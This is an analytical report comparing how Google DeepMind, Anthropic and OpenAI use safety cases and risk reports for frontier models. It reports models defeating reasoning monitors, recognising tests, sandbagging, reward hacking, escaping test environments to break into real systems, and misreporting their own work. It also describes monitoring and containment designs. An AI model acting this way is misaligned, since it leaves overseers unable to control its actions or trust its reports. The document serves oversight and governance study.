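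| Critical level for misuse, such as cyberattacks | Assessment with a safety case | No safety case |
| Critical level for AI research | Assessment with a safety case | Assessment with a safety case, for high-risk uses |

These rules would never require the company to write a safety case like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model lacks a dangerous capability. They require a safety case only after a model has such a capability, when the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. A model that becomes stealthy and aware enough to threaten human control needs only periodic risk assessments. This part of the framework requires a safety case when, for example, Google's use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress.

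The framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function". Google (2026) elsewhere identifies a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. No outside reviewer has to agree. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the governance section "thin". If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the approvers can also conclude that releasing Google's adds little risk and count that in favor of approval.

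Google DeepMind does not promise to publish its safety cases. It aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its newest flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), then published the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (quoted in thezvi, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

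Google can therefore no longer rely on the simple argument it made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and has moved from arguing that the model is unable to scheme towards arguing that it can be controlled. Google monitors the model's actions and written reasoning, and has a team to respond to alarms. According to thezvi, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, and can often defeat the monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Both findings make the reviewers' worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, more pressing. Google does now examine sandbagging when it assesses chemical and biological risks.

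In its headings on loss of control, Google calls its analysis an "assessment" and not a safety case, though it has some parts of one, including threat models, findings and a list of key assumptions. It is unclear whether the framework required a safety case for Argon. The rule applies to a model that "has reached" a critical level, and Google wrote only that it could not rule out Argon approaching two of them. An outsider cannot tell whether the approvers received an unpublished safety case or decided they did not need one.

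Google released Argon in stages, which gave it more chances to change course than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trusted cybersecurity specialists got access first, and Google planned to add paying customers before a wider release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's account of its safety work, came out on 13 October, almost two weeks after the announcement.

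According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said at the announcement that its engineers were already using Argon every day, including to move large bodies of code, and that a team of Argon agents had changed how its data centres use memory. Barrett and colleagues had asked whether "internal deployment" meant a research lab or the whole of Google. For Argon, it evidently extends well beyond the lab.

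## Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models. It now publishes a broader Risk Report every three to six months, in which it makes a case for how much risk its models still pose. During this period it also dropped a promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Readers can now see much more of the company's reasoning, but they have less assurance about what it will do if it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

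### From affirmative cases to sabotage reports

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to make an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. According to Anthropic (2026), this meant identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

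Anthropic wrote a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025. It did not think the model had reached the threshold, so Anthropic (2025) called the report "not currently load-bearing", meaning that no decision under the policy depended on it. The company stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and published the report on 28 October, five months after the model's release.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of sabotage by AI models. A model that does much of a company's research could, for example, bias the training of its successor or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. The report rates the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

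Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and judged that it, too, fell short of the threshold. But the company admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence, and called the judgement "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the policy required one, and published the report on Opus 4.6 five days after the release.

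Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 starts from the company's expectation that its current training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own. An alignment assessment, which combined simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early users and tests by outsiders, found no sign of such goals. Anthropic argued that the model could not have undermined this assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. The report then goes through specific routes to disaster and estimates how strongly various factors would hinder each one.

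Google DeepMind had argued only that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to scheme. Anthropic relied more on evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked goals that would lead it to scheme. That is harder to establish, but the argument does not automatically fail when models become more capable.

| Report | Published | Main model and its release | Stated risk from misalignment | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
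| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | Opus 4, May 2025 | Very low, not negligible | 28 October 2025 |
| Sabotage report | 10 February 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Very low, not negligible | 12 March 2026 |
| First Risk Report | 24 February 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Very low | 8 May 2026 (automated research only) |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026, and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | 20 October 2026 (misalignment) and 5 November 2026 (automated research) |

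Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, about two months before models of that class went on general release. The update covers, among other things, whether the model could keep secrets and how much of its reasoning people could not read.

Anthropic redacts parts of the public versions of these reports. Its policy lets it withhold material for legal reasons, to protect privacy or trade secrets such as training methods, or to avoid helping someone cause harm.

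### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report. It keeps the demand for a strong safety argument mainly as a recommendation to the whole industry. If AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely, their developer "should make a strong argument" that they will not. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

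Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports. Each report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk, such as one doing large-scale research without supervision. It must describe the threats, evidence and safeguards, state how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review earlier decisions and acknowledge where the company's practice departed from what the last report described.

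Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis, usually in the system card. For an internal model, it must publish the discussion within 30 days of deciding that the model requires one.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about the models. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to appoint directors. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on how much risk other developers are creating anyway.

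Version 3.0 requires external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and is redacted so heavily that an outsider could not assess its conclusion. A heavily redacted report on a model just below that level therefore needs no outside reviewer. When review is required, the reviewers receive the report after executives have approved it and within a week of the board and the trust. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, and hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report. In April, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

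The most controversial change concerned pausing. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 requires it to delay in two situations, both of which involve highly capable models:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay until it does or until it loses its lead.
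- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. It must then do at least as well as they do, and delay until it can.

Anthropic and two rivals might all have highly capable models, while one rival has weak safeguards. In that case neither duty applies, so Anthropic may continue even if it cannot show that its own model is safe. It would have to admit the danger in its Risk Report and explain why it was continuing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

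Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. In January 2025, Greenblatt predicted that companies without a convincing safety case would go ahead anyway for much the same reason. Anthropic's policy now permits going ahead without one in some circumstances.

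### Whether a report without a stopping condition can matter

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks it broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and that relying on a policy Anthropic can rewrite at any time means trusting Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk.

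If the next Risk Report rates the risk of misalignment as "moderate", version 3.0 does not require any particular response outside the two situations above. The executives could cancel a release, add a safeguard, or publish the rating and carry on, and any of these would comply with the policy. The report may therefore record their decision accurately without having influenced it.

Anthropic can fairly reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The company had always been free to revise the policy, and it did so before the promise became hard to keep. A stopping condition that management will rewrite once it starts to constrain the company could mislead outsiders more than an honest statement that there is none. In version 3.1, Anthropic also made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

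Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company by pointing to its conduct. In a reply to Calvin, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work, and he believes it gave up a good part of its lead over rivals.

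If he is right, Anthropic accepted a costly delay that no rule required. Version 3.0 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The example is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's management will sometimes hold a model back, but not that it does so because of its Risk Reports. Thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

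A better argument for the new timetable comes from METR (2026), which considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model on the day of its public release. By then, employees may have been using the model for months. The drawback is that a periodic report isn't tied to a particular decision, and nobody has to delay anything until it is finished.

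### What METR saw and where it disagreed

For the pilot, Anthropic asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR for criticism. Team members Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review, and Anthropic published it and METR's review with the report. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

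METR (2026) again received an unredacted text for Opus 4.6. It reviewed the version of 11 February, Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March, and METR published its reviews of both on 12 March. Anthropic also revised its first Risk Report while METR was reviewing it. METR's involvement evidently affects the documents, and this has some value because later reports build on earlier ones. But Opus 4.6 had been on sale for five weeks by the time METR published these reviews.

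METR's (2026) review of the first Risk Report dealt only with the danger that AI would automate research. It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but wanted better surveys of how the company's employees work with the models, with a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also raised the possibility that models would speed up AI research substantially before they could automate it fully.

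METR reviewed the August report twice, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

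To review the section on automated research, METR had extensive unpublished data as well as the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

This disagreement matters because a warning has to come early to be useful. Two parties can agree that the risk is low today and still disagree about whether it is time to prepare for something worse. METR published its view on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned. Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

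None of METR's published reviews came before the release of the main model it covered. The internal reviewers are better placed because, under version 3.0, they comment before the executives approve a report, but that report may cover models that customers have already used for months.

### The higher rating of August 2026

The system card for Opus 5 still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in July 2026, but the card for Opus 5.5 rated it "low" in September. Anthropic had already raised the rating in its Risk Report of 14 August, so the change did not come from anything new about Opus 5.5. The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though it acknowledged that the evidence could still support the old rating.

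The argument on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims and depends heavily on two of them. One is that undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The other is that the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of such hidden misalignment and that safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe 60% of the time. The remaining risk is 0.4%. If the chance of hidden misalignment is really 5%, the remaining risk is 2%, and the safeguards are too weak to make up for that error. Anthropic supports its low estimate with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment of the finished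 models.

The incidents cast doubt on that assessment. In cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner, Anthropic's models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one case Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Less than four weeks after the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

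Recklessness in pursuit of a test score is different from the hidden, pervasive misalignment that the company's argument addresses, and Anthropic was still investigating how far the models had understood what they were doing. But if its tests missed the recklessness, readers have less reason to trust them to find misalignment, which a model might be trying to conceal.

The company was also slow to find the incidents. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that one from April went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin to search its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that staff were assembling material for METR when they discovered that their first search had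 missed some transcripts. Those transcripts included a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic therefore published two reports in February rating the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, without knowing that an early version of the model had broken into a stranger's system a few weeks before. The rating may still have been right, because it concerned catastrophes and the break-in was not a catastrophe. But neither Anthropic nor METR could consider the most relevant event of that winter. The case also suggests that external review can uncover more when it requires raw transcripts than when it relies on a finished report. METR read the full sabotage report in March without learning of the break-in, and Anthropic found it only after METR needed raw transcripts in August.

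### What made Anthropic stop

Anthropic changed its training and testing in 2026 and described most of the changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Several of them concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and receives a reward for success. A model can learn to get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

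| What Anthropic did | When in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training | February | Staff saw signs of reward hacking |
| Limited Mythos-class models to selected partners | February to June | Safeguards against cyberattacks were not ready |
| Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | April | Flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could fix them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning |
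| Paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After the July disclosures | The break-ins |
| Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | After the July disclosures | The break-ins |

The last two pauses led the company to change its safeguards. It built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the attempt and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to better-isolated machines and asked outside testers to follow new rules. It resumed the evaluations once these measures were in place. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed too, though some environments were still awaiting review.

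No Risk Report appears in the table's last column. Staff watching a training run noticed the reward hacking. The break-ins prompted both the summer pauses and the higher rating, so the report of 14 August was itself a result of the incidents. The new rating did not prevent the release of Opus 5.5 in September. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, but that it was not slowing development broadly. Companies withhold models for many reasons, including cost, so the lack of a planned release is weak evidence that the risk assessment stopped anything.

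Anthropic also ran an experiment that gave its engineers more information than a rating could. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. The result suggests that reward hacking in training can make a model dangerous elsewhere, which gives the company a specific reason to repair or remove faulty environments. In April it had found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

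The Risk Reports have some use, since the August report contains admissions that reflect badly on the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months, ending in April 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy, which counts such filters among the company's protections, took effect during that gap, and the first Risk Report came out the same day. The Nimrod safety case had a similar flaw, because it described the aircraft as designed rather than as it actually was.

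The August report also covers several lapses in training, which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one production run, for example, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. On another occasion it let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, which would weaken much of the evidence on alignment. A company can report such problems only if it looks for them, and an obligation to review past practice twice a year may make it do so.

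### The five questions for Anthropic

1. Anthropic published both sabotage reports after releasing the models they concerned, and its Risk Reports come out on a schedule unrelated to any release. The April update on Mythos Preview was the best timed, since general release was still two months away. The August report also has a section on reviewing models before employees begin to use them, which is when a bad finding would be cheapest to act on.
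2. Employees write the reports, and other employees and METR challenge them. In August, Claude reviewed the misalignment assessment as well. It may have caught some errors, but a model's opinion on whether its own developer has good reason to trust it should not count for much.
3. Version 3.0 specifies no level of risk that would by itself stop a release. The duty to delay applies only to highly capable models, and then depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.
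4. Nobody relied on the pilot, by Anthropic's own account. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now have to approve each Risk Report, so at least two people with authority should have read it. An example of a launch that they postponed because of one would be more convincing.
5. Outsiders can read the argument apart from its redactions, and they have METR's opinion of some sections. Most employees can read the full text and report breaches of the policy anonymously. Investors have become another audience. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic described the break-ins in a filing to the US securities regulator on 26 October and admitted that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Shareholders can sue over a misleading filing, which gives the company another reason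 to be accurate.

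## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote their published safety cases about models that already existed. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases before they start or continue a large reinforcement-learning run. Such a run rewards a model for success at a huge number of tasks, and may make it much more capable within weeks. The model acts throughout the run, often by writing and running code, so it can do damage long before anybody considers releasing it.

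A safety case for a training run concerns a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI can test the model that goes into the run and copies saved along the way, but it must predict what the finished model will be like. However, it can still easily change the tasks, the rewards or the security of its computers, or decide not to start.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete safety case for any training run as of early December 2026. Outsiders have to judge how it uses safety cases from its guidelines and from its actions during a summer and autumn when it stopped work several times.

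### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI already had a rule about dangerous models in development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

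In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August it announced that it was also pausing internal work on its forthcoming model Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Tests had suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

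OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as their developers intend. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI let the largest run go ahead on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

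On 14 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we now formulate explicit safety cases in advance of" reinforcement-learning runs that the company expects to increase capability significantly, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*. Six days later a model in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

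OpenAI published its guidelines for training cases on 28 September, during that stoppage. The same day, news came out that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model less than a month old.

### What a training case should contain

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how a company runs and approves its training, and incident investigation.

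The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical safeguards under three headings. The middle column below is an interpretation of what the evidence would have to support.

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence and measures that OpenAI wants |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The run will not teach the model to misbehave | Reviews of training data by people and by AI agents, graders that penalise cheating, analysis of earlier runs, tests of the model's behaviour |
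| Containment | The model cannot reach systems outside its test environment | Attacks on the company's own defences, using copies of the model saved during training |
| Monitoring | Staff will notice misbehaviour in time to stop it | Live detection that misses very little, alerts to a person on call, automatic pauses, transcripts that nobody can alter |

The arguments under the headings depend on one another. A company that is unsure whether its training produces good behaviour has to rely on containment, and it has to use monitoring to catch failures of both.

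Monitoring on this scale is hard because even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. If a run produces a million transcripts a day and ten are dangerous, a detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will raise about a thousand false alarms a day. OpenAI therefore uses several stages. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious activity to AI investigators that use more computing power and decide whether to alert people. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

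OpenAI also wants to keep a model's written reasoning useful as evidence, so the automatic graders that assign rewards should not have access to it. A model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave the plan out.

The guidelines include at least one kind of stopping rule. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for it. For example, suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of a company's tests. If it mistook every test for real work, the company can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. If it recognised 900 of them as tests, perhaps only 100 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and the upper limit on that rate rises to about 3%. The Indian Express gives no figure for the threshold, so an outsider cannot tell how much recognition OpenAI would tolerate.

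After an incident, the company should look for the root cause and disclose what it finds. It should also be able to trace what else it used the misbehaving model for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can remove the effects.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. It was still writing a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

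Thezvi thinks carrying out the full list would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today" but would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that a developer who lists the ways a run could go wrong will leave some out. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

Tests that OpenAI described in July, before disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack, illustrate his second point. OpenAI was testing new safeguards for a model trained to work on long tasks. The safeguards missed some misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated all of it low in severity. In one of these cases, the model had tried for no good reason to get into other employees' computers, and failed. The rating is reasonable if severity means the harm done, but an author trying to predict the next run would probably care more about the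 attempt.

### Who can stop a run

A second Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, describes the approvals OpenAI proposes. Several senior managers, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

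As written, this veto is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework, under which safety staff advise and the leadership decides. One person with doubts can stop a run without first having to convince others.

Three vetoes add more protection if the three people think differently. If each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. If they all relied on the same briefing, the chance could stay close to 50%. Three organisations approved the Nimrod safety case, and each could assume that another had checked it.

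OpenAI's reorganisation in July makes independence harder. Its safety teams began reporting to a new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The company's chief research officer said safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* notes that safety staff who work beside the model's developers can catch problems before the important choices are made, but a separate team is better placed to oppose the people whose job is to make the model more capable. A training case needs staff who work beside the developers to write it and a separate team to review it. If the "head of safety" in the guidelines is the head of safety systems, one of the three people with a veto reports to an executive who is also responsible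 for research.

The guidelines also include dissents and "pre-mortems", exercises in which staff imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why. These work only if people feel free to speak. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They warned in an open letter that their dismissal could discourage colleagues from discussing risks. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders lack the evidence to settle the dispute, but even if OpenAI is right about the three, other employees may have become more cautious.

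OpenAI has built a central control that halts a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop a run. Deciding to give that order takes longer. Under the August rules, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

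OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but the engineers who built the monitors knew about this attack, and systems usually do better on incidents their builders already know about.

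### Whether a safety case stopped anything

OpenAI attributes its pauses to incidents and test results. In its post of 18 August, it gives two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra, and does not mention safety cases.

The Astra pause of 7 August is good evidence that a written rule can change a decision. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level, tests suggested that Astra might have reached that level, and OpenAI stopped work that did not meet the stricter standard. Forkast describes the hold on the largest run as the first time a frontier developer had stopped its largest training effort over safety, "an operational decision triggered by an internal risk threshold". This somewhat overstates the threshold's role, since OpenAI also names the attack as a reason. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its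 AI Training*, attributes the slowdown to the model that escaped from its test environment. Postponing a planned run also costs less than abandoning a half-finished one.

If OpenAI used a safety case for any of these decisions, it was most likely the decision to let the largest run go ahead on 28 August. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence first and described how it would get it. Seventeen days later, Altman wrote that the company "now" prepared safety cases before such runs, so it may well have written one for this run. If so, the case supported going ahead. That may have been the right decision, but without the document nobody outside OpenAI can tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

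The September incident is awkward for OpenAI because it came six days after Altman's statement. The run may have had no safety case, since Altman referred only to runs that OpenAI expects to increase capability significantly. If there was one, it either missed the weakness or accepted it as a known risk. The case could still have had some value. Suppose it said that the model would probably stay contained, and that staff would notice within half an hour if it did not. The first claim would have been wrong and the second right. An honest case would then have to state lower confidence in containment before the next run.

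OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, a type of decision the September guidelines do not cover. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely than its predecessor to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused the week before.

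Tests of the model's behaviour evidently changed this decision. It is less clear that safety was the deciding factor, because an assistant that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Skipping a release was also easier for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was so new and the company hoped to train more models from the same base. By November, OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, but Altman's makes the episode weaker evidence of restraint.

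Sceptics can point to other motives for slowing down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage may lose less by pausing some training. OpenAI was also under legal pressure by November, when California sued it. The state's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its models in 80 incidents and put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

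The best argument on OpenAI's side is that it stopped its most capable models for eleven days and accepted the continuing burden of monitoring. Greg Brockman, its president, said that it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These sacrifices make it hard to dismiss the changes as public relations. They are evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but a company can do that without basing any decision on a safety case.

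Most likely, incidents and tests led to the stops, and OpenAI developed its safety cases in response. That order is not a reason to criticize OpenAI, since many industries adopted safety cases after disasters. But OpenAI has not reported delaying any run only because its safety case was weak.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that the company moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, which describes his essay, he blames culture more than any missing rule. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with redundant systems to catch human error. If he is right, the new guidelines may help less than they appear to, because people who are rushing a launch can also rush its safety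 case.

### What the November account adds

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which extends the company's account to the rest of a model's life. It divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This partly fills the gap left by the September guidelines.

OpenAI's safeguards change as a model moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's behaviour, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of containment. In internal deployment, employees may let a model use the internet, their messages, the company's code and parts of its infrastructure, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's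 behaviour and on controls in the system around it. It monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

The middle stage should be reviewed separately because testing beforehand can miss a lot. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of its model for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that its earlier evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored access with better monitoring. A safety case for this model would have been wrong if nobody had revised it after the first few weeks of use.

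The November wording leaves OpenAI considerable discretion. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and reach. Its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The wording doesn't specify which decisions must go to the group, though there is an innocent explanation for "may", since a committee of senior staff doesn't need to discuss every small update. OpenAI also requires a "safety review", which need not involve a safety case.

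### The outside assessors

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its work on alignment and safeguards, and described their assessments as "complementing our safety cases". thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

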